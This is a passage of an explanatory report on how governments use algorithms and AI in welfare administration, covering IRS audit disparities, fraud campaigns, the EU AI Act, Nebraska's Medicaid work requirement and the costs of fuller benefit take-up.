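The clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters comes from the US tax system. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a cash benefit for low earners, through tax refunds. It chooses most of its EITC audits automatically and doesn't know taxpayers' race. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

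The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, had data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014. They estimated each person's race from their name and neighbourhood and checked the method against voter records in which people had stated their race. Most of the gap came from EITC claimants. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of others, and it was more likely to audit Black claimants than others who had underpaid by similar amounts.

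An EITC claimant can underpay tax by claiming a credit they don't qualify for or by hiding income. According to government documents, the main IRS programme for EITC audits looks for wrongly claimed credits. To find out what would happen if it looked for all unpaid tax instead, the researchers needed audit results for people the IRS had not picked, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Amsterdam lacked this kind of data when it built Smart Check. The researchers trained two models on the EITC claimants among the audited taxpayers and had each choose 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate.

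| How the audits are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices, 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Model looking for wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Model looking for all unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The people who underpay most are business owners who hide enough income to appear eligible for the EITC, and they are disproportionately not Black. Most wrongly claimed credits involve a child who doesn't meet the rules. Black claimants make this mistake more often, probably in part because the rules stop an unmarried person from claiming a partner's child, even one they help support.

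A more accurate model with the same target would not remove the gap. The researchers simulated an auditor who knew exactly how much credit each person had wrongly claimed. That auditor would still pick 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others. The rest of the actual gap seems to come partly from prediction errors. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack details of the father.

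Cost helps explain why the IRS might prefer the narrower target. An audit of an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs $370 in staff time, and any other EITC audit costs $23. Changing the target would raise the share of expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and so the average cost from about $33 to about $345. The IRS would also find about $4,200 more per audit, easily covering the extra cost. But per dollar of staff time, it finds roughly $180 with the cheap audits and about $29 with the expensive ones. An agency short of auditors therefore has a reason to keep checking poor families by post, even though better-off claimants owe more.

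These audits cost little partly because they place a burden on the claimant. The IRS usually holds back a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit and generally disallows the credit if the person doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that people who don't reply may still be eligible, and that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers. Robodebt treated people who didn't reply in much the same way.

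Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize wrongly claimed credits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* attributes the focus on the EITC partly to its improper payment rate, which rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and partly to how quickly staff can finish the audits. When a taxpayer hides business income, the improper payment rate includes only the credit wrongly paid as a result, not the rest of the unpaid tax.

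The study has limits. The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the researchers inferred its target from public documents and from how closely their credit model reproduced the actual audits. Their figures describe returns from the 2010s. But it is one of the few studies of government algorithms with data on randomly chosen cases, and it shows that a model with no information on race can treat racial groups very differently because of what officials set it to find.

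### Politics

Stories about fraud push governments to check more. In 2013, reports of Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits led to a much harsher fraud policy. The United States is now running a similar national campaign. On 16 March 2026, President Trump set up a Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, chaired by Vice President JD Vance. The campaign was still under way in October, according to the White House's *Trump-Vance Administration Leads Nationwide Coalition in Fighting War on Fraud* (2026).

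The White House's *Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to list the transactions most open to fraud. Its suggested examples include new enrolments and recertifications, the steps at which Indiana lost so many people. The task force must also look at ways to withhold federal money from states with weak controls. The order's stated aims include protecting benefits for eligible Americans, but it has no provision for counting wrongful refusals, so it doesn't create a similar financial risk for states that refuse too many people.

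The campaign does address a real problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, “Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud”* (2026) reports that fraudsters took more than $100 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, partly because applicants could vouch for themselves. It also cites an official estimate that federal agencies lose between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud.

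But tighter checks on claimants often do not affect the people behind the largest thefts. The order's leading example, Minnesota, includes a charity that stole nearly $250 million by billing for children's meals it never served. Asking poor families for more documents would not have exposed the fake meal sites. The order then cites the state's SNAP error rate of nearly 9% as if it were the same kind of problem, although most SNAP overpayments are honest mistakes.

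The campaign is also partisan in its targets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Launch Vance-Led Anti-Fraud Task Force* (2026), the president and his allies have mostly highlighted allegations in Democratic-led states, though the president denied that party was a factor. Vance has since published a six-point pledge for public officials to sign. In *JD Vance's War on Fraud*, GovIntegrity (2026), a newsletter on government fraud, welcomes the attention but complains that the pledge includes no measure of whether government is becoming harder to defraud. Without such a measure, officials may cite arrests and cancelled claims as proof of success, whether or not the claims were fraudulent.

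Deaths and wrongful accusations push agencies toward including more people. South Korea widened its search after further deaths, and the Dutch outreach bill followed the childcare scandal. More often, though, governments scrap the tool that caused a scandal without helping people who are missing out. Robodebt's victims eventually got refunds, but that did not help unemployed Australians who had never claimed benefits.

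A scandal may not make a government cautious for long. Australia's benefits agency has been careful with machine learning since the Robodebt scandal, but two years after the royal commission reported, the government launched a home care tool whose results assessors can't override. The government seems to have learned to be careful about AI and debt notices, but not to let staff correct a computer.

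Public opinion doesn't clearly favour rationing or expansion. In the OECD's 2024 survey of 27 countries, 40% of people thought that using AI to process applications was good for those who use public benefits and services, and 25% disagreed. Only 44% were confident that governments would wait to use AI until it was safe and trustworthy. In a 2022 Australian survey that the OECD cites, 60% supported developing AI in general, but only 31–39% supported it in particular social service settings. These surveys measured attitudes to AI, so they can't show whether voters would rather governments caught fraud or found people who are missing out.

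The surveys do suggest that distrust makes outreach harder. In the OECD survey, 37% of people did not trust their government with data it collects about them through digital tools and AI, while 32% did. An agency can run a fraud check on a claimant who distrusts it, but a letter offering help works only if the person answers it.

### Vendors

Medicare's pilot is the clearest example of a contract that rewards exclusion, because its contractors earn a fee when a refusal stands and nothing when they approve a request. A contract can have a similar effect without paying for refusals, as in Indiana, where IBM paid damages for slow decisions but not for wrong ones.

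A flat price removes the direct reward, but vendors still describe their products in terms of what the buyer wants. SAS calls its SNAP tool "Payment Integrity" and gives figures only for the overpayments it has found. Florida's budget sets an error target for its vendor but no target for wrongful refusals. The federal anti-fraud order could increase this demand, since it directs the task force to consider how agencies can use contractors to detect fraud.

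But vendors can't be the main cause, because two of the most harmful cases didn't depend on one. Australian officials devised Robodebt themselves, and the Dutch tax authority ran its own fraud operation. Policy in Practice sells software that matches benefit records, much as fraud teams do, but its customers in London and Wales used it to find pensioners who were missing out on benefits. Vendors will probably sell tools for either purpose if someone has a budget for them.

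Governments could also pay vendors for successful outreach. In the Pennsylvania experiment, a fee of 5% of the first year's food aid would have covered the cost of the letters and phone help. Such a fee would need safeguards, because vendors would have reason to push doubtful claims and ignore people who are hard to reach.

### How typical are these cases?

Nine cases can't show how often governments use automated tools to shut people out. Courts, auditors and reporters investigate harm, so the best-documented systems are mostly ones that went wrong. Surveys of government AI suggest most of it does more ordinary work. The OECD cites a 2021 survey of 166 government agencies worldwide in which 26% already used chatbots and another 59% planned to within three years. Outreach was rare, but the OECD found some. Madrid's city council uses an automated assistant to phone people over 75 and ask whether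 they are lonely, and caseworkers have followed up with more than 600 of them.

Public registers give a less selective picture. As of May 2025, a European Union observatory had identified 115 uses of AI in social protection, 58 by national governments and the rest by regional and local ones. The US Department of Health and Human Services listed 272 uses in 2024 and classed about half as support for its own work, such as summarising documents. The department also runs research and public health agencies, so many of the uses have nothing to do with benefits.

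Registers are also incomplete. They list AI, so they would leave out Indiana's call centres and Robodebt's averaging, and could leave out Australia's home care tool, which the health department says isn't AI. Agencies also control what they publish, and DWP blanked out parts of the record for its fraud model. A register that counts a chatbot and a score applied to a million claims as one entry each gives little idea of how many people each tool affects.

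Reports of success are also biased. The researchers who evaluated Togo's phone model had also built it, and the Madrid figure of 600 people means little without the number the assistant called. Quiet exclusion may be the most underreported outcome. Wu and Meyer could measure Indiana's losses only because a third of the counties kept the old system. If a state switches every county at once, as a national programme usually would, researchers are much less likely to find out how many people dropped out.

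The strongest evidence that agencies lean towards exclusion comes from sources that don't depend on scandals, such as Britain's spending on fraud work and the OECD's review.

### Courts and disclosure

People who think a system has wronged them can sue, but they need to know how it reached its result. For *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. The cases cover government benefits, employment, housing, credit and insurance, health care, criminal justice and online platforms.

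| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among finished cases, claimants with some access to the evidence won 93%, and those without access won 9%. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it can't show that access causes success. The coding probably widens the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that already have a stronger case. Stewart also coded all 168 cases alone, and only 11 cases without access had finished.

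Still, the pattern matches what happened in the benefit cases. The Dutch court that ended SyRI objected mainly that outsiders could not check it. Indiana's highest court required notices that explained precisely why the agency had refused someone. But Stewart's main argument is that a good explanation is not always enough. Someone told that their risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision but be unable to show that it was wrong.

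Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision with changed information to see whether the result changes, without revealing the program's code. An older Australian could find out whether one badly recorded answer had lowered their funding level. The idea would help less where the tool correctly applies a bad rule. Similarly, six claimants against online platforms in Stewart's own cases had full access to the evidence, but all lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

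Courts also tend to act late. Indiana's ruling on notices came more than two years after the state had dropped IBM's system, and some Robodebt victims will wait until 2028 for compensation. Routine disclosure could reveal problems sooner. Scotland plans to require public bodies to log every project that uses AI in a public register, and a US executive order requires federal agencies to publish inventories. But to judge whether a tool excludes people wrongly, outsiders also need to know how many people it flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and what happened to the people concerned.

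### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to judge who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. High-risk systems must meet stricter rules, including requirements for risk management and monitoring after launch.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets these categories. Unlike the US anti-fraud order, the section on benefits names wrongful exclusion as a danger, along with singling people out for inspection and giving them lower priority. A system that flags claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if an official makes the decision, because a flag can delay or stop someone's money. A system that only grants benefits is also high-risk,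 because a mistaken award can lead to a demand for repayment.

Some outreach falls outside the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's examples, the benefits category does not cover AI that only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses the results to rank or exclude them. Nor does it cover AI that suggests suitable services and fills in applications without judging eligibility. But software that checks whether people qualify for a health screening before inviting them is high-risk.

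By the same reasoning, a town could use AI to write to everyone who seems to be struggling without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it would have to meet them if the AI first checked who was entitled to help. That gives the town a reason to write to more people and accept some wasted letters, which is usually the better approach to outreach. A score like the one in Los Angeles would probably be high-risk, since it helps decide who gets scarce places.

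An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the start of the EU's rules for high-risk uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Systems that public authorities are already using by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An agency that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, unless it significantly changes the system, while one that waits until January 2028 would have to comply from the first day.

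The guidelines are not yet final. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, though national regulators will probably follow them.

If the Act had been in force at the time, it would have covered the Dutch childcare model and Smart Check. It would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt, because it applies to AI and Robodebt only divided a yearly income by 26.

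## What more capable AI changes for the welfare state

Robodebt used simple arithmetic to produce unlawful debts, so a government does not need advanced AI to exclude people on a large scale. Better AI mostly lowers the cost of checking eligibility and the staff time needed for each case, and an agency can use either saving to include people or to exclude them. AI also makes it much easier for claimants to fill in forms and write appeals, which raises spending whether or not the agency wants it to.

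### Medicaid's work test

The biggest current test of low-cost eligibility checks is a new US Medicaid rule, created by the same 2025 law as the SNAP penalty. From 1 January 2027, many adults aged 19 to 64 must work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their coverage. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) reports that the rule will affect about 20 million people in 44 states. People with disabilities or serious illnesses, caregivers and parents of young children are exempt. Supporters argue that the rule will move people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

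Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018. People had to report their hours each month, at first only through a website, and anyone who fell short for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for the New England Journal of Medicine and found no significant change in employment. More than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about it.

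Nebraska is trying to avoid a repeat by relying more on records it already has. It started eight months early, in May 2026 for new applicants and in July for people already enrolled. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs that the state can confirm the status of about 74% of people without asking them for anything. The state matches data using fixed rules, and nothing in his description suggests machine learning. One rule passes anyone who earned at least $580 in a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Another exempts people whose medical records show both a serious diagnosis and something like a recent hospital stay or a wheelchair order.

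Passing people automatically helps even those who would never have opened the letter. Both sides of the argument favor it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses Through Effective Implementation* calls automatic checks the most effective way to protect eligible people. In CMS's announcement of 13 November 2026, Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at the federal level, said that a person whose work shows up in state data "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

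The other 26% have to submit information themselves. That is some 18,000 people if, as KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports, about 70,000 Nebraskans are subject to the rule. According to The Washington Times (2026), a state that can't verify someone's status must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply.

Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it under the requirement. Among those cut off at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state asked for. The true number could be much higher, because the state turned away another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", a category it had not explained.

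The Georgetown centre opposes the rule, and a missing reply doesn't prove that someone qualified. Some of these people had presumably moved away or knew they didn't meet the requirement. But the pattern resembles Arkansas, where most of the people at risk did qualify.

Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs that he would watch the number of appeals as the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state was getting decisions right. Appeals are a poor measure for this group because someone who did not answer the first letter is unlikely to file one. The interviewer, Dan Gorenstein, raised the same objection. The state would learn more from random checks on closed cases.

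### People the records leave out

Of the 2,449 Nebraskans who kept coverage by meeting the requirement rather than being exempt, 97% qualified through the income test. Only about 70 qualified by volunteering, studying or documenting their hours. The state gets payroll data from employers without any effort by the worker, but unpaid or cash-in-hand work may leave no record.

Medical records have a similar gap, because Medicaid holds claims only for people it has already treated. This probably helps explain why the rule seems to hit new applicants harder than people already enrolled. The matching can fail even for patients. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who heard that he had lost his coverage.

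Better AI could shrink this group, because it can use evidence that a fixed rule can't, such as a doctor's notes or a photo of a handwritten payslip. It could also make more detailed eligibility rules practical. In June 2026 the federal government proposed a stricter definition of "medically frail", under which a condition must significantly impair a person's ability to meet the requirement. People can vouch for themselves in 2027, but from 2028 they will probably need proof such as a doctor's note. No agency could afford to have staff review medical evidence for millions of people every year, but software that reads the notes might make such reviews affordable.

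Of the 43 states subject to the mandate, 29 had planned to accept people's own declarations and only five had said they didn't want to, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the federal rule generally lets people rely on a declaration only once while they stay enrolled. More than two dozen states have sued over the stricter standard.

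When checks become cheaper, states can also run them more often. Suppose a state has to ask 26% of people for proof at each check, and a tenth of those it asks don't reply. Each check then removes 2.6% of people, and two checks a year remove 5.1%. Now suppose AI matches records so well that the state has to ask only 5% of people, but checks have become so cheap that it runs them every month. Each check removes only 0.5% of people, but twelve remove 5.8%, so the better technology excludes slightly more people over the year. Indiana's paper-based checks showed the same pattern, with the heaviest losses in the programme that checked people most often.

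Some states seem inclined to check more strictly. In a survey reported in KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (2026), most states were choosing less restrictive policies, but seven planned to start early or verify more strictly than the law requires.

States have little financial reason to hold back. Setting up the checks will cost an average of about $15 million per state, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026). Across 44 states that is $660 million, or about 2% of one year's share of the projected $325 billion in savings. CMS (2026) also lists $200 million in federal grants and more than $600 million in support pledged by technology vendors.

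The savings come from Medicaid covering fewer people. Forecasts of how many fewer vary widely. CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research group, projects between 4.9 million and 10.1 million in 2028. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured by 2034.

Under CMS's November announcement, states can delay the losses by running the checks from January but not refusing or removing anyone until the end of June 2027. They have until 11 December to choose (Galewitz 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). By 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay (Casolo 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). States that use it could check what the people they would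 have cut off were actually doing, which would give them a measure of wrongful exclusion that most agencies lack.

### Phone lines that create their own queues

People who can't pass the automatic check need help from staff, but Nebraska's Medicaid agency isn't adding any staff for the new rule. When a Tradeoffs producer called its helpline, she waited about 30 minutes and was cut off once.

Missouri's food aid phone lines were worse, with an average of 54.5% of calls ending before the caller reached anyone. The state expected SNAP applicants to use these lines for their compulsory interview, and at the worst point about half of all refusals were for reasons such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

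*Due Process on Hold* uses the call data from that case to model such a queue. People who need food aid call again after hanging up, whereas the standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that callers who hang up never call back and so shorten the queue.

Suppose 1,000 new people call each day and staff can complete 700 calls. On the standard assumption that people who hang up don't call back, the line gets 1,000 calls a day and 300 people give up. But if 80% of those who hang up call back, the line gets 2,200 calls a day, 1,500 of which end in a hang-up. The number of people who give up is still 300 a day, but they do so after several attempts each, and everybody waits much longer.

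By the same arithmetic, if each call took 30% less time, the same staff could complete all 1,000, and the repeat calls would disappear too. Missouri had between 200 and 300 staff split among several tasks and estimated that it needed more than 400 to answer calls alone. In the model, the state could get the same improvement with fewer hires if it also shortened calls or recertified people less often. Asking for fewer extra documents would also help, because each request tends to cause another call.

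An AI assistant that finds the right rule or summarises a file during the interview could therefore shorten the queue without making any decisions. Federal rules require eligibility staff to be public employees hired on merit, so a state probably can't hand the interview to a chatbot. *Due Process on Hold* cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided its answers were accurate. For example, if caseworkers simply accepted its answers, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would make a new caseworker who is right 70% of the time more accurate, but an experienced one who is right 95% of the time less accurate.

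States have started with simpler tasks. According to KFF, a small but growing number of Medicaid programmes use AI to help enrollees, mostly through chatbots that answer questions or tools that update contact details. An out-of-date address is one of the most common reasons people miss notices, so even updating addresses could help some people keep their coverage.

### When anyone can fill in the form

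Claimants can use AI without waiting for the agency to adopt it. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had been rejected for SNAP at least once. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a state policy manual and let participants question it about a sample refusal letter or their own experiences. The assistant could ease some of the existing burdens on claimants. Participants thought people would ask more freely because a machine wouldn't judge them, which matters for a benefit that some eligible people avoid out of shame.

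The assistant also created new burdens, many of them about trust. Participants often preferred the AI or a caseworker with little evidence of which was more accurate, and Jo and colleagues want agencies to publish that evidence. Someone who believes a wrong answer may not apply, or may report their income incorrectly and have to repay benefits later. The study is a poor guide to how most applicants would manage, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, nine of the ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and participants rated their own digital skills at 4 out of 5 on average.

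But assistants like this would weaken the sorting that Nichols and Zeckhauser expected from a tedious form. A form that software completes in a minute deters almost nobody who has the software, but it still deters people with no phone, poor eyesight or little confidence with computers, who are often the people the benefit is for.

Appeals could increase too. Only a few hundred people have asked for a review of their home care decisions in Australia. If AI-drafted letters led 5% of the about 200,000 people assessed in a year to ask for one, reviewers would face 10,000 cases. Reviewers would find more mistakes, but waits would grow unless the government hired more reviewers or automated the reviews.

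AI also helps criminals, who stole heavily from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, to make false claims. A language model can write thousands of plausible applications, and image tools can produce a convincing payslip. Agencies will probably stop trusting declarations and uploaded documents and rely instead on records that come straight from employers, banks and tax offices. That is a sensible defence against fraud, but it favours people whose circumstances those records cover.

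### What full take-up would cost

The effect of easier claiming on a budget follows from a simple identity:

spending = entitled people × take-up × average award

Suppose a million people are entitled to a benefit worth an average of £3,000 a year, and 62% of them claim it, which is the latest take-up rate for Britain's Pension Credit. The government spends £1.86 billion a year on the benefit. If take-up rises to 90%, spending rises by 45% to £2.7 billion, even though the eligibility rules and payment amounts are the same.

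That figure assumes that new claimants are due as much as existing ones, but so far they have been due less. In the Pennsylvania food aid experiment, the averages imply that people who enrolled because of letters and phone help got about 54% as much as those who enrolled on their own. At that rate, spending would rise by about 24%. But the people in the experiment who never responded looked needier, so an assistant that reached everyone could raise the figure towards 45%.

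Better checking would recover some of the money. Overpayments make up about 10% of Pension Credit spending, so eliminating them all would cover less than a quarter of a 45% rise. A government that wants to spend no more than before has to change one of the three terms.

| Response | Change needed in the example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Spending rises by £840 million a year | Taxpayers, or other services |
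| Cut awards | Average award falls from £3,000 to £2,067 | Everyone who already claims |
| Narrow the rules | Entitled people fall from 1 million to 689,000 | People just inside the old limits |
| Add new hurdles | Take-up falls back to 62% | Whoever can't clear the hurdle |

Cutting awards spreads the same money over more people, so it is less harsh overall than it looks. The 620,000 existing claimants each lose £933 a year, while 280,000 people who previously got nothing each gain £2,067. Whether this is fairer depends on which group is poorer. Narrowing the eligibility rules puts the whole loss on people near the limit, but legislators at least have to vote for it and voters can see it.

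Adding hurdles is the easiest response politically, because nobody has to announce that fewer people will be paid. An agency could justify the hurdles as protection against AI-written claims, and sometimes that would be true. Software can't clear hurdles such as in-person interviews and identity checks at an office, but these are also hard for disabled people and those who live far away. The Medicaid work rule is partly a hurdle of this kind, since many of the people who lose coverage in Nebraska lose it because of missing information.

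### Better targeting, and who still supports it

Economists have a more hopeful argument about what a government can do with good information. In a 1978 paper on "tagging", George Akerlof compared a state that guarantees everyone a minimum income with one that can identify a group containing all the poor. The guarantee and the state's other spending are both shares of average income, and one tax rate on all income pays for them:

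- without tags, tax rate = guarantee + other spending
- with tags, tax rate = (share of people tagged × guarantee) + other spending

If a state guarantees everyone a minimum income of 40% of the average, and its other spending takes another 15%, the tax rate has to be 55%. If it can limit the guarantee to a quarter of the population, identified by tags such as age or disability, the rate falls to 25%. It could also choose a rate in between and give the tagged group more than before. AI could supply better tags than age or disability alone, as phone data did in Togo when the government had no register.

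The formula assumes that the tag finds every poor person, but Togo's model missed about half of the poorest, and under tagging a poor person without a tag gets nothing. People may also change their behaviour to get the tag. The argument supports giving more to people in need only if the state passes the savings on to them. The Medicaid work rule similarly uses data to sort people, but the projected $325 billion in savings goes to the federal budget and does not improve coverage for those who stay on Medicaid.

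Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made the best-known political objection to targeting benefits at the poor in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). Using data on eleven wealthy countries from around 1985, they found that the countries that targeted benefits most narrowly tended to reduce poverty and inequality less. They argued that this happens because middle-class voters support a larger welfare budget if they benefit from it. For example, a country that spends 10% of national income on benefits and gives the poor 30% of that transfers 3% of national income to them, while one that spends 5% and gives them 45% transfers only 2.25%.

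Later research has weakened the claim. When Ive Marx, Lina Salanna and Gerlinde Verbist revisited it in 2013 with more countries and newer data, they found that the link between targeting and redistribution had become very weak. If anything, the countries that targeted more redistributed more, especially where total spending was high. So narrow targeting doesn't inevitably shrink a welfare state, and a government that maintains its welfare spending can probably use AI to target it better. But these studies compare whole countries, so they can't show what happens when one country abruptly narrows a benefit that many of its voters receive.

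### Jobs and the tax base

All of this assumes that the number of people entitled to support and the money to pay for it stay roughly the same. Advanced AI could change both. In the average wealthy country, personal income tax and social security contributions raise about half of all tax revenue, mostly from people's pay. If AI shifted a tenth of all pay to the owners of companies and computers, revenue would fall by up to 5%, less any extra tax those owners paid. If some workers also lost their jobs, more people would qualify for benefits.

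The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood take this further in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They argue that AI able to do virtually all paid work could gradually erode revenue from taxes on labour, and later from taxes on human consumption. They suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first, and eventually taxing the AI systems or the capital behind them. This is a forecast about a possible economy, and the timing is uncertain. The effect on the benefits budget would depend largely on whether governments changed their taxes before pay began to shrink. A government that waited would face more claims with less revenue, and it would have far better tools for refusing those claims than Indiana or Australia had.
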